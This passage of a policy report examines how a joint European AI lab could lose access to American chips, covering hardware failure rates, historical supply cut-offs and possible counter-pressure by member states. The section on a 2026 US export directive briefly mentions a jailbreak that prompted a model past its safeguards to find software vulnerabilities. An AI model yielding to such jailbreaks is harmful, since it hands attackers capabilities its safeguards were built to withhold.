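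Stronger controls on the chips themselves are still at the research stage. CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, a think-tank report that recommends the EU invest in them, calls them unproven and acknowledges that no complete solution exists. It also warns that privacy and security concerns might make the chips unusable for a cautious buyer. A lab therefore could not order the chips Belfield describes, which wait for every member's approval before a large training run, for 2027.

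### How fast a fleet shrinks without spares

Accelerators also fail in normal use, so a supplier can reduce a lab's computing capacity over time by refusing to provide spares. The published failure figures come from clusters whose owners could get replacements, so any estimate for a lab that can't has to be based on those.

The best recent data are from Meta. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs. That is 0.84 per server a year. Of the 678 interruptions they list, 214 came from the GPUs' memory, computing circuits or thermal parts. With eight GPUs to a server, and each of those interruptions counted as a dead GPU, the annual loss would be

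0.84 × (214 ÷ 678) ÷ 8 ≈ 3.3%.

This count includes some GPUs that will have worked again after a restart, which makes it too high. However, Meta aggressively isolates misbehaving GPUs, so the count misses those removed before they could interrupt the job. It also misses some GPU faults that are listed under another category.

Older figures are higher. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs and had 220 interruptions in 54 days from faults in the GPUs or their memory. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts this to a failure rate of about 9% a year, again treating every fault as permanent. The highest figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. Its GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing, which *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts to 0.3 failures per GPU a year.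 At that rate, about 26% of the GPUs would fail within one year if none were replaced.

The table applies these rates to a pool of 11,400 chips. The last column shows how long the lab could still put 10,000 of them on one job.

| Assumed annual loss | Working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Falls below 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Meta, 2026) | 11,060 | 10,400 | 9,790 | about 4 years |
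| 9% (Llama 3, 2024) | 10,370 | 8,590 | 7,110 | about 17 months |
| 26% (Titan) | 8,440 | 4,620 | 2,530 | about 5 months |

For planning, a rate of 9% seems sensible. It is well above Meta's recent rate, which leaves some room for ageing and for repairs that the lab's own staff can't do. Some evidence suggests that hardware lasts longer. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, cites a claim by Amazon's cloud division that it has never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020, but Amazon can get spare parts. He also cites an anonymous comment about an academic cluster that lost under 20% of its GPUs in six years, though this is weak evidence.

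Microsoft's Project Natick is a better test, because nobody could repair the servers during their two years in a sealed capsule under the sea. Fewer than 1% failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that people attribute this partly to the absence of staff bumping into machines and pulling the wrong cables. Today's accelerators run much hotter than those servers did, but technicians in a lab without spares should still avoid handling working machines.

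The evidence on repair is more worrying. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed the vendor to fix them. If none of the failed hardware were repaired, a cluster would lose between 21% and 46% of its hardware in the first year. A lab would lose less, because it could move working parts between broken servers and buy ordinary drives and cables from anyone. But the gap between IBM's figures and Meta's 3% suggests that skilled repair staff may be as valuable to the lab as a stock of spare chips.

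Losses also won't be as even as a fixed percentage implies. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) studied a 504-GPU cluster of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and found that the machines operators had to exclude were concentrated in part of it. If a few weak machines cause most of the problems, the fleet may shrink quickly at first, then more slowly until the remaining machines start to fail from age.

### Losing rank while the machines still run

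A cluster that never lost a chip would still fall behind. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months since 2019, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a lab whose cluster was one-tenth the size of the largest machine when deliveries stopped would have

1/25 of the largest machine's performance after one year, and 1/156 after three.

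If the cluster also lost 9% of its chips a year, it would be at about 1/207 after three years, so wear adds fairly little to the decline. Even if the growth of the leading machines slowed to a doubling each year, a cluster that lost no chips would be at 1/80 after three years.

A supplier's refusal would cause only part of this fall. EFAI's planned pool is a fixed number of GPU-hours a year, so its lab would lose ground to the largest American companies even with every supplier's help. It would lose ground less quickly with that help, because each new generation of chips does more in an hour. The damage from a refusal is the difference between the frozen cluster and the one the lab could otherwise afford.

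How much that matters depends on the research. A lab that wants to train the largest models would be unable to compete within about two years. One that looks for new learning methods could test many of them on older chips and use better algorithms that others had published in the meantime. Its results might well be better in the third year of an embargo than in the first, even as its rank in computing power fell sharply.

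### A training run when support ends

Suppose the lab starts a 90-day training run on 10,000 of its own 11,400 chips, and the supplier ends all support on the tenth day. Over the remaining 80 days, the lab would lose about 230 chips at a failure rate of 9% a year, or about 730 at Titan's rate. The 1,400 idle chips, about 12% of the total, would cover either loss. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) calculated that a large system would need 5–20% extra capacity anyway to keep running through GPU failures.

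At Meta's interruption rate, the run would stop about three times a day and resume from a checkpoint, with or without the embargo. Meta's 32,000-GPU job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training. The embargo would be more dangerous if the machine were new and the run hit a numerical bug that only the vendor's engineers understood. The lab might then have to abandon the run, even though nobody had tampered with its hardware.

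A run on rented chips would end the same day. A run on a mix of public and private chips might do no better, because ordinary synchronous training needs every chip working at once. If a private partner withdrew 3,000 of the 10,000 chips, the other 7,000 would stop too, and the lab would have to set the job up again for a smaller cluster. Salpekar and colleagues have built a system that divides a run into groups of several thousand GPUs, so the others continue when one group drops out. They designed it for hardware failures, but it could also help a lab whose partner had left. Without such a system, the lab would be wise to keep long runs on public machines and use the partners' chips for short experiments.

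## When suppliers and their governments have used this power

No dispute has yet shown how Washington or an American supplier would treat a joint AI lab. But other joint bodies have depended on American rockets, uranium and office software, and several of those relationships went badly.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*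 (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

Under Lutnick's order, Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But "foreign person" included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everybody.

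Anthropic and the administration disagree about the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model past its safeguards, which Amazon researchers had used to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that weaker models it tested could find the same vulnerabilities. Its account is self-interested, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

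Neither account suggests that anyone meant to hurt America's allies, but losing the models weakened the allies' cyber defences, according to Axios. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, says that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreign nationals. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that such letters don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This meant that State Department officials, who were the most likely to ask how the letter would affect allies such as Germany and Japan, did not have to formally approve it.

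The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic describes these organisations as American, so its international partners were still waiting for access. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman quoted by Fortune (2026), said the aim was to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. He said in a post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now presented.

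Anthropic's concessions included training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government early access to future models and their safeguards, share information about misuse promptly, and provide computing power for official testing. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for this and offered no appeal.

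The order also affected companies that had not received it. After a government request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate voluntarily.

Machines that a joint lab owned would be safe from a shutdown like this one, but BIS can use the same kind of letter to stop chips before they ship. Its letters to Nvidia in August 2022, about the A100 and H100, and in April 2025, about the H20, required the company to get a licence for sales to China. The June letter shows that BIS can also use this method in a way that hurts friendly countries, and that doubtful legal authority may not delay it. The Harvard essay argues that a reply from an AI model probably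 isn't a "release" of technology under the export rules. A customer sued on that ground on 23 June, but by then Anthropic had complied for eleven days with an order that it called disproportionate.

### The International Criminal Court's e-mail

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague has more than 120 member states, but the United States is not one of them. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with an executive order under which the US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions made it a crime for American companies to provide him with services.

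In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft e-mail account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider, and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Many European politicians took this to mean that Microsoft had cut off the ICC. Microsoft denied this, saying that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC and had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Its wording left open who had closed the account.

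In Microsoft's version of events, the case is much smaller than its reputation suggests. Only Khan lost an account, up to three months after the sanctions against him began, and roughly 1,800 workplaces kept their software. But Microsoft didn't claim that it could have kept serving Khan. It was probably as reluctant as any company would be to lose the trust of European governments, but the American order still took precedence.

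The court did not withdraw the warrants. In autumn 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace its Microsoft office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs assembled by a company the German government owns. By then the United States had also sanctioned several of the court's judges and deputy prosecutors, so the court had reason to expect to lose more accounts.

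Sanctions of this kind could affect a joint lab through its director. If the US government sanctioned the director, the lab itself would not automatically be sanctioned. But the vendor's engineers could no longer safely answer the director's emails, and the vendor's lawyers might prefer to suspend the whole support contract until US officials clarified what was allowed. The members could solve the problem by appointing a different director, which is presumably what the US officials would want.

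Switching suppliers would be harder for a lab than it was for the court. Replacing a word processor causes some irritation and takes a few weeks of retraining, but no German state company sells an accelerator that would fit into the lab's existing racks and run its existing code.

### CERN's licence bill

For about twenty years, CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, bought Microsoft's software at an academic discount. Microsoft then decided, without any government being involved, that CERN didn't qualify as an academic institution. When the contract ended in March 2019, Microsoft moved the laboratory to a new contract that charged by the number of users, and CERN announced that its licence costs would rise more than tenfold.

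CERN negotiated a gradual increase over ten years. If the price rose by the same percentage each year, a tenfold increase would work out at

10^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 26% a year.

CERN had expected the change and had started the Microsoft Alternatives project (MAlt) about a year earlier, partly to avoid depending on any one vendor and to keep control of its own data.

MAlt had mixed results. CERN moved its telephone, chat and login systems to open-source software or programs its own staff wrote. E-mail and office documents were harder to move, and CERN appears to have kept Microsoft's products for both, eventually switching to the cloud versions. If CERN, which employs hundreds of people who write software for a living, could only partly leave a supplier, a new lab shouldn't assume that its staff could do better with a far more specialised product.

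This is close to a textbook case of hold-up. CERN had trained its staff and built its systems around one product, and the price rose when the contract came up for renewal. Whether Microsoft was exploiting CERN or just ending a generous discount is partly a matter of opinion, since other large organisations had already been paying commercial prices. Nothing in CERN's public account suggests that Microsoft wanted any influence over CERN's research.

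### A launch with conditions

In the mid-1960s the US government held up licences for large American computers that the CEA, the French atomic energy commission that now works with AMD, wanted to buy. It did so because President Johnson's administration opposed France's nuclear weapons programme. France started the Plan Calcul in 1966 to build its own computer industry, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

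The next dispute was over satellites for telephone calls. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites, and to launch them on a European rocket called Europa. The last version of Europa failed on its only flight in 1971, and its sponsors abandoned the rocket in 1973. The United States was the only Western country able to put the satellites into the right orbit.

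The United States agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites if they remained experimental. The owners could use them to test equipment and carry demonstrations, but not to sell a commercial service that competed with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The owners accepted this condition and gave up that potential business. American rockets launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, and both worked well.

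France and West Germany both belonged to Intelsat, whose agreement required members planning a separate international satellite system to consult it first, so that the new system would not do it significant economic harm. President Nixon's 1972 launch policy made American help for such satellites depend on Intelsat's approval. The United States, which had the largest share in Intelsat, could therefore present a condition that suited its own industry as protection for an organisation that France and West Germany had joined. A supplier state could similarly argue, and might be right, that it should not sell chips to a second joint AI project because the project would undermine the first one's safety rules.

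European governments agreed in 1973 to develop another rocket, Ariane, which first flew in December 1979 and later took about half of the world market for commercial launches. Symphonie was only part of the reason for Ariane, though it is often cited as the whole reason. French officials had wanted a European rocket for years, and the American conditions gave them a very good argument for one. Europe had no rocket of its own for this work for eight years after Europa's last flight.

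### Intelsat under American management

Intelsat began under American control. Its founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, when the United States was far ahead in satellites and most members had no space industry. Members voted in proportion to their investment. The American share began at 61%, and the agreements guaranteed that it would not fall below 50.6% during the interim period. Important decisions needed the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block any decision but needed some support from other members to make important ones. MacAskill's proposed AI project, in which the United States would hold 52%, has a similar balance.

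Much of the American influence came from management. The members appointed Comsat, a private American company created by an act of Congress, to run the system. Comsat drew up the technical plans and handled the contracts. Hughes, another American company, built the first satellite, and American firms won nearly all of the early work by value. The agreements required Intelsat to choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time, and to spread contracts among members when bids were equal, which they seldom were. European governments were paying for work that made American manufacturers better at building satellites, so each European bid was less competitive than the last.

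Nobody had broken a rule, and the members had agreed to this influence, so it doesn't meet the definition of capture, but it had many of the effects that people fear from capture. An AI lab that asked its main chip supplier to design its machines and run its purchasing would probably see similar effects, even if the supplier's staff were scrupulously honest.

The other members eventually obtained better terms. The interim agreements had called for a conference on permanent ones, which opened in Washington in 1969. The permanent agreements, signed in 1971 and in force from 1973, limited any member to 40% of the votes on the board, and Comsat's role as manager ended in 1979, fifteen years after the founding.

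The fixed date for renegotiation helped the members, and any group of governments can write one into a founding agreement. It also helped that the United States needed them, because an international telephone call requires a country at the other end. An American chipmaker has no comparable need for a European laboratory, so a joint lab could be sure of only the first advantage.

### Euratom's uranium

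Nuclear fuel supply is a closer parallel to chip supply, because a reactor, like a lab with its own cluster, keeps running for a while after deliveries stop. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), founded by six countries in 1957, relied heavily on the United States for enriched uranium during its first two decades.

In March 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear explosive, the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Congress wanted countries that bought American nuclear fuel to get US consent before reprocessing it, which separates out plutonium that can be used in bombs. Euratom's existing agreement with the United States did not require this consent. The Act allowed exports to Euratom to continue for two years if Euratom agreed within 30 days to discuss a new agreement.

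Euratom didn't agree to talks in time, mainly because France objected to reopening a valid contract under threat. The United States stopped licensing exports to Euratom in April. Euratom accepted talks in July, and the licences resumed. No reactor is known to have shut down in the meantime.

Euratom conceded little more than talks for the next 17 years. The Act let the president extend the exemption for one year at a time, and Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton did so every year from 1980 to 1995. The new agreement, signed in November 1995, recognised American consent rights, but the United States also consented in advance to reprocessing at an agreed list of European plants.

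Europe's bargaining position had improved greatly by then. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and Eurodif, a consortium led by France, were both enriching uranium by 1979, and the Soviet Union was also selling enrichment. An American refusal in 1990 would have lost American suppliers business and might not have changed what Euratom did. Its members had started both ventures before the 1978 dispute, partly because they already disliked depending on one supplier. In 1974 the American authorities had stopped accepting new enrichment contracts because their plants were fully booked. That ordinary shortage may have encouraged European enrichment as much as any threat did.

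For 16 years, the Community's fuel supply depended on an annual exemption that each president granted but was legally free to withhold. This was very different from a cut-off, but it might still have worried a utility planning a reactor with a forty-year life.

### SWIFT and the Iran sanctions of 2018

SWIFT, the Belgian payment-message cooperative, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, as European law required. In 2018 European governments wanted Iranian banks to stay connected. President Trump had left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May, and the United States was due to restore its sanctions on Iranian banks in November. Britain, France and Germany still supported the agreement, and the EU revived its "blocking statute", a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

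SWIFT was a European company under European law, serving a policy that European governments supported. The US government had no right under SWIFT's charter to instruct it and sold it nothing it needed. But the US Treasury could sanction SWIFT, and perhaps the banks whose executives sat on its board, and those banks could not function without access to dollars. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin warned publicly that SWIFT could face sanctions if it served listed Iranian banks. In November 2018 SWIFT suspended some of those banks. It called the step regrettable and said it was acting to protect the stability of the wider financial system. It did not mention US sanctions, and citing them might have amounted to admitting that it had broken European law.

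France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX in January 2019 to settle trade with Iran without SWIFT or dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023. European banks and exporters showed little interest in it because they had far more business to lose in the United States than they could win in Iran.

For a joint lab, this is the most discouraging of the cases. SWIFT had the support of its own governments, a law on its side and six months to prepare. It complied because the people who had to carry out the decision were personally and commercially exposed to the United States. A joint lab's partners and contractors, including the European ones, would be in a similar position. Bull, for example, could not keep building machines with AMD processors if Washington barred it from receiving American technology. But the dollar gives the United States much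 more leverage than any one supplier's product does. The United States also used it here against Iran, its adversary for forty years, so the case doesn't show that it would threaten European banks over a research laboratory.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has also prepared to limit its allies' access to chips but did not do so. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, would have let ten EU members, including France and Germany, buy chips freely. The other 17 would have faced limits, as reported in Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Five of the nine supercomputers that the EU had commissioned through EuroHPC were in those 17 countries.

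Two of EFAI's seven founders, Luxembourg and Poland, were on the limited list. The rule would have capped each such country at 790 million TPP, BIS's measure of processing performance, through 2027, apart from chips for specially approved operators and small orders. At about 15,800 TPP for an H100, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips.

Either country could have housed EFAI's whole planned pool of about 11,400 H100s within its cap, but Poland would have needed special approval for a gigafactory with 100,000 of them. The members' unequal rights to the hardware would have been a more awkward problem for a joint lab. Sites in Germany or Finland would have been simpler to supply than sites in Luxembourg, however the members had agreed to distribute them. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European confederation of AI laboratories, told Science|Business that he could not imagine a reason to exempt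 Germany but not Luxembourg.

Exporters had 120 days to comply. European commissioners protested, as did Nvidia, which stood to lose sales. On 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Trump administration's reasons included the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with "dozens of countries" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). No European government is known to have made any concession in return.

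In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the press release was a rule that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, since the government has five years to prosecute a violation. BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in the same measure that introduced the controls on remote access. For 18 months, therefore, a chip sale to Poland could break a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. According to the November text, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

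A possible second example came in March 2026, when the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip exports without announcing a replacement. The source for this, Tech Jack Solutions' *US Commerce Department Withdraws AI Chip Export Rule*, is weak and relays a Reuters report. Withdrawn drafts are common in Washington, and it is hard to know how close this one was to becoming law.

The Diffusion Rule ended because a new president disliked his predecessor's policy, and the allies benefited. If the election had gone the other way, the rule's limits would probably have taken effect in May 2025, so the way it ended offers little reassurance.

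### What a list of quarrels can show

The table covers the cases in which someone used the power.

| Target | Who acted | Notice | What the target gave up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964–79 | US government and Comsat | Terms known at the founding | Control of management, most early contracts | New agreements in force from 1973 |
| Symphonie, 1974 | US government | Terms known before the launch | Commercial use | Europe built its own rocket |
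| Euratom, 1978 | US Congress | 30 days | Its refusal to hold talks | Yearly exemptions, then a new agreement in 1995 |
| SWIFT, 2018 | US Treasury | Six months | Service to some Iranian banks | The European substitute closed in 2023 |
| CERN, 2019 | Microsoft | About a year | Its academic discount | Price rise spread over ten years |
| ICC, 2025 | US president, through Microsoft and banks | Three months or less | The prosecutor's account, but not the warrants | A change of office software |
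| Anthropic, 2026 | US Commerce Department | About 90 minutes | Tighter filters, early access for officials | Controls withdrawn after 18 days |

No company in these cases cut off a joint body on its own initiative. Microsoft raised CERN's price, and Comsat's plans favoured American bidders, but governments were behind every refusal. This suggests that a lab should expect its suppliers to press it over money and contracts, and that the risk of a cut-off comes from the suppliers' home governments.

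Good relations with the supplier's government offered limited protection, partly because its measures were often aimed at other problems. Congress was concerned about India's bomb when it stopped Euratom's fuel. The Treasury was targeting Iran, and Lutnick's officials were worried about a jailbreak. A joint lab could be on excellent terms with Washington and still lose a delivery because of a rule aimed at smugglers in Southeast Asia. The ICC and Symphonie are the clearer examples of pressure directed at the joint project's own work.

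The targets with an alternative seem to have given up less. Euratom had European enrichment plants on the way, and the ICC could change its software without dropping the warrants. Symphonie's owners had no other rocket and accepted the American terms in full, and SWIFT's banks had no substitute for the dollar. However, CERN had at least partial alternatives and still paid more. Seven cases are also too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

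None of this gives a rate. These cases are known because they were quarrels, so they can prove that a lever exists and show how it works, but they can't tell a lab how often anyone pulls it. To estimate that, one would need to count the purchases that went smoothly as well. EuroHPC's first nine supercomputers are a start. All of them use American processors, and no American refusal to supply any of them is publicly known. But nine is a small number. If each purchase had carried a 28% chance of refusal, independently of the others, there would still have been a

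0.72⁹ ≈ 5%

chance of nine clean deliveries. The record therefore makes frequent refusals unlikely without showing that they are rare. The nine machines also came from an unusually calm period in transatlantic relations, and none was large enough to worry an American AI company.

The list may also understate the power, because a threat that works early leaves no dispute to record. If a lab's director drops a Chinese partner after a friendly conversation at an embassy, no government has to refuse a licence, and the lab's members may never learn that there was a decision they could have voted on.

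## Whether members can bind suppliers by counter-pressure, contract or treaty

If Washington refused to license a joint lab's next accelerators, the Dutch government could in principle refuse to license ASML's next machines for American chip factories. This ability of a lab or its members to harm a supplier or supplier state in return is called counter-leverage. Members could also try to prevent a refusal by getting promises from suppliers and their governments before the lab depends on them. Governments have tried both methods, though never for an AI lab.

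### What members could withhold

EFAI includes the Netherlands and Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. South Korea and Japan aren't members, but MacAskill would make both founders of his project. The table lists what these four countries could withhold from chipmakers. The times in it are rough estimates, except the one for servicing.

| Product | Country | When chipmakers would feel the loss | How American law reaches it |
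|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines (ASML) | Netherlands | After a year or more, because factories keep the machines they have | American parts, including the light source |
| Servicing of installed machines (ASML) | Netherlands | Within 12–18 months | American parts and software |
| Optics (Zeiss) | Germany | Only after ASML's own deliveries slow down | Mostly through ASML |
| High-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung) | South Korea | Within weeks or a few months | American tools in Korean factories |
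| Wafers and light-sensitive chemicals | Japan | Within a few months | Weakly, since they contain little American technology |
| Coating and etching tools (Tokyo Electron) | Japan | After a year or more | American components |

The servicing figure comes from IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) and refers to the older ASML machines in Chinese factories. The newest machines are more delicate, so TSMC might have trouble sooner. A refusal to sell new machines would take longer to hurt. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers have already stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

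Withholding memory would take effect fastest of these measures, because every advanced accelerator needs it and chip designers don't hold large stocks. South Korea could also target one company by stopping sales to Nvidia while still supplying AMD. But SK Hynix would lose its biggest customer, and Micron, its American competitor, would want the business.

Lithography is a better-known threat but an expensive one. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, or

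€32.7 billion ÷ 365 ≈ €90 million a day.

Eleven days without sales would therefore cost ASML about as much as EFAI's entire first phase. Some of those sales would only be delayed, but a Dutch government is unlikely to take this risk over one delivery of 5,000 accelerators. The threat would be more credible as a response to a general American embargo on Europe.

American export law can forbid ASML to sell to China, but it can't make ASML sell to an American factory. Washington couldn't overrule a Dutch refusal, so it would have to retaliate. It could do so easily, because an ASML division in San Diego builds the light source for every machine (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). If the Commerce Department stopped exports of the light source, ASML couldn't finish a machine for anyone.

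ASML also has little business in Europe to protect. Casteels puts the region's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at under 1%, and Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026) reports that the company sold no new machines there in the first half of 2026. Under EU law, export licences are a national matter, so EFAI's other members couldn't order The Hague to withhold one. The EU's anti-coercion law of 2023 allows joint export restrictions after a majority vote, but the procedure takes months and the EU isn't known to have used it.

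### The quarrel over the Match Act

A current dispute suggests how firmly these governments would act. The US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the chipmaking-tools bill now in the defence package, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on China. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would claim jurisdiction over the allies' tools. As introduced, the bill covers any foreign-made item with any American content, including nearly everything ASML builds. JPMorgan analysts cited by Alliancy think the bill could leave ASML's 2028 revenue about 10% below forecasts.

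Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insisted that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. France's trade minister promised "a response" if the bill hurt European companies. He also told Bloomberg that Paris would not "react impulsively", according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

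CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that the Dutch and the EU would consider countermeasures if the bill passes. A trade expert in the article suggests using the EU's blocking statute, which failed to stop SWIFT from cutting off Iranian banks in 2018. So far the Dutch have mainly lobbied, and no European government is known to have threatened to withhold machines from American factories.

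They have not yet made that threat openly, though they may be saving it or making it in private. A tenth of ASML's revenue is at stake, and ASML is the most valuable listed company in Europe's history. If that hasn't led them to threaten openly, a research lab's delayed order probably wouldn't either.

### China's rare-earth controls

China made a similar threat work in 2025. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and lasers. In April, days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began to require licences to export seven of them. In October it added five more and claimed control over foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or used Chinese processing technology, as Skillings (2026) describes. The October rule, in effect China's own foreign direct product rule, covered products with "even traces"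 of some metals, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025).

The October controls disrupted trade before they took effect. Beijing announced them on 9 October, to start on 8 November, but Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* reports that goods were soon stuck in ports and that even exporters with valid permits delayed their shipments. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of the month. China suspended the October package for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies.

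*China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says China's controls "helped pressure Washington to back down". Tariffs were part of the same bargain, so it is hard to know how much the controls contributed. But Washington did give up an export control, at least for a year, within about three weeks of a threat.

The concession didn't stop Washington from issuing its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, days before the two presidents met again. China's commerce ministry called the rule a violation of the two sides' understandings and warned of countermeasures. A week before the rule, Beijing had extended the pause on its newer rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. After the summit, despite its complaint, it also extended the pause on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January.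 The April controls on rare earths remain in force. A ban on mineral exports to American military users also remains in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

The two governments also recorded their concessions differently. The consultancy BRG's *Don't Celebrate Yet* points out that the United States wrote its suspension into a published regulation with a fixed term, while China let its officials decide how quickly to issue licenses and how much paperwork to require. Beijing could therefore slow shipments again without announcing anything. A lab that negotiates with Washington should ask for any concession to be written into a published regulation.

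### Why a coalition of allies is weaker than China

A single Chinese ministry can stop rare earth exports, and China's refineries don't depend on American parts. A coalition would need matching orders from several governments, most of which rely on the United States for their defence. China would also lose less money, because rare earths and the magnets made from them earn it a few billion dollars a year at most, a fraction of what ASML earns for the Netherlands. And China could direct its ban at American buyers, while withholding ASML's machines could hurt TSMC, ASML's largest customer and the maker of the lab's own chips.

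In October 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested responding to China's rare-earth controls by restricting sales of ASML's older machines. China then accounted for just over a quarter of ASML's quarterly revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. The Dutch government did not impose the ban.

The Dutch government had a worse experience that autumn with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The economics minister took emergency powers over the company at the end of September because he feared it would move technology and production to China. Within days Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. Beijing eased the ban after its truce with Washington, whose terms Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*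 (2025) summarises. The Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, is more hopeful about small groups of countries. She argues that middle powers can deter a superpower by combining specialities such as lithography, purified silicon or photonics to bargain collectively. This is plausible for a standing arrangement in which everyone knows the response in advance. But Liu also gives an example of such pressure backfiring. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own producers.

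Threats tend to lose force with repetition because they push their targets to find other suppliers. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the trade war of 2018–19, in which American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. Many would then keep the new supplier even if it cost more. Similarly, every European threat to withhold lithography would give Washington another reason to fund an American rival to ASML. Counter-leverage is probably strongest if members rarely use it, and best suited to deterring an embargo on all of them.

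### The lab as a customer

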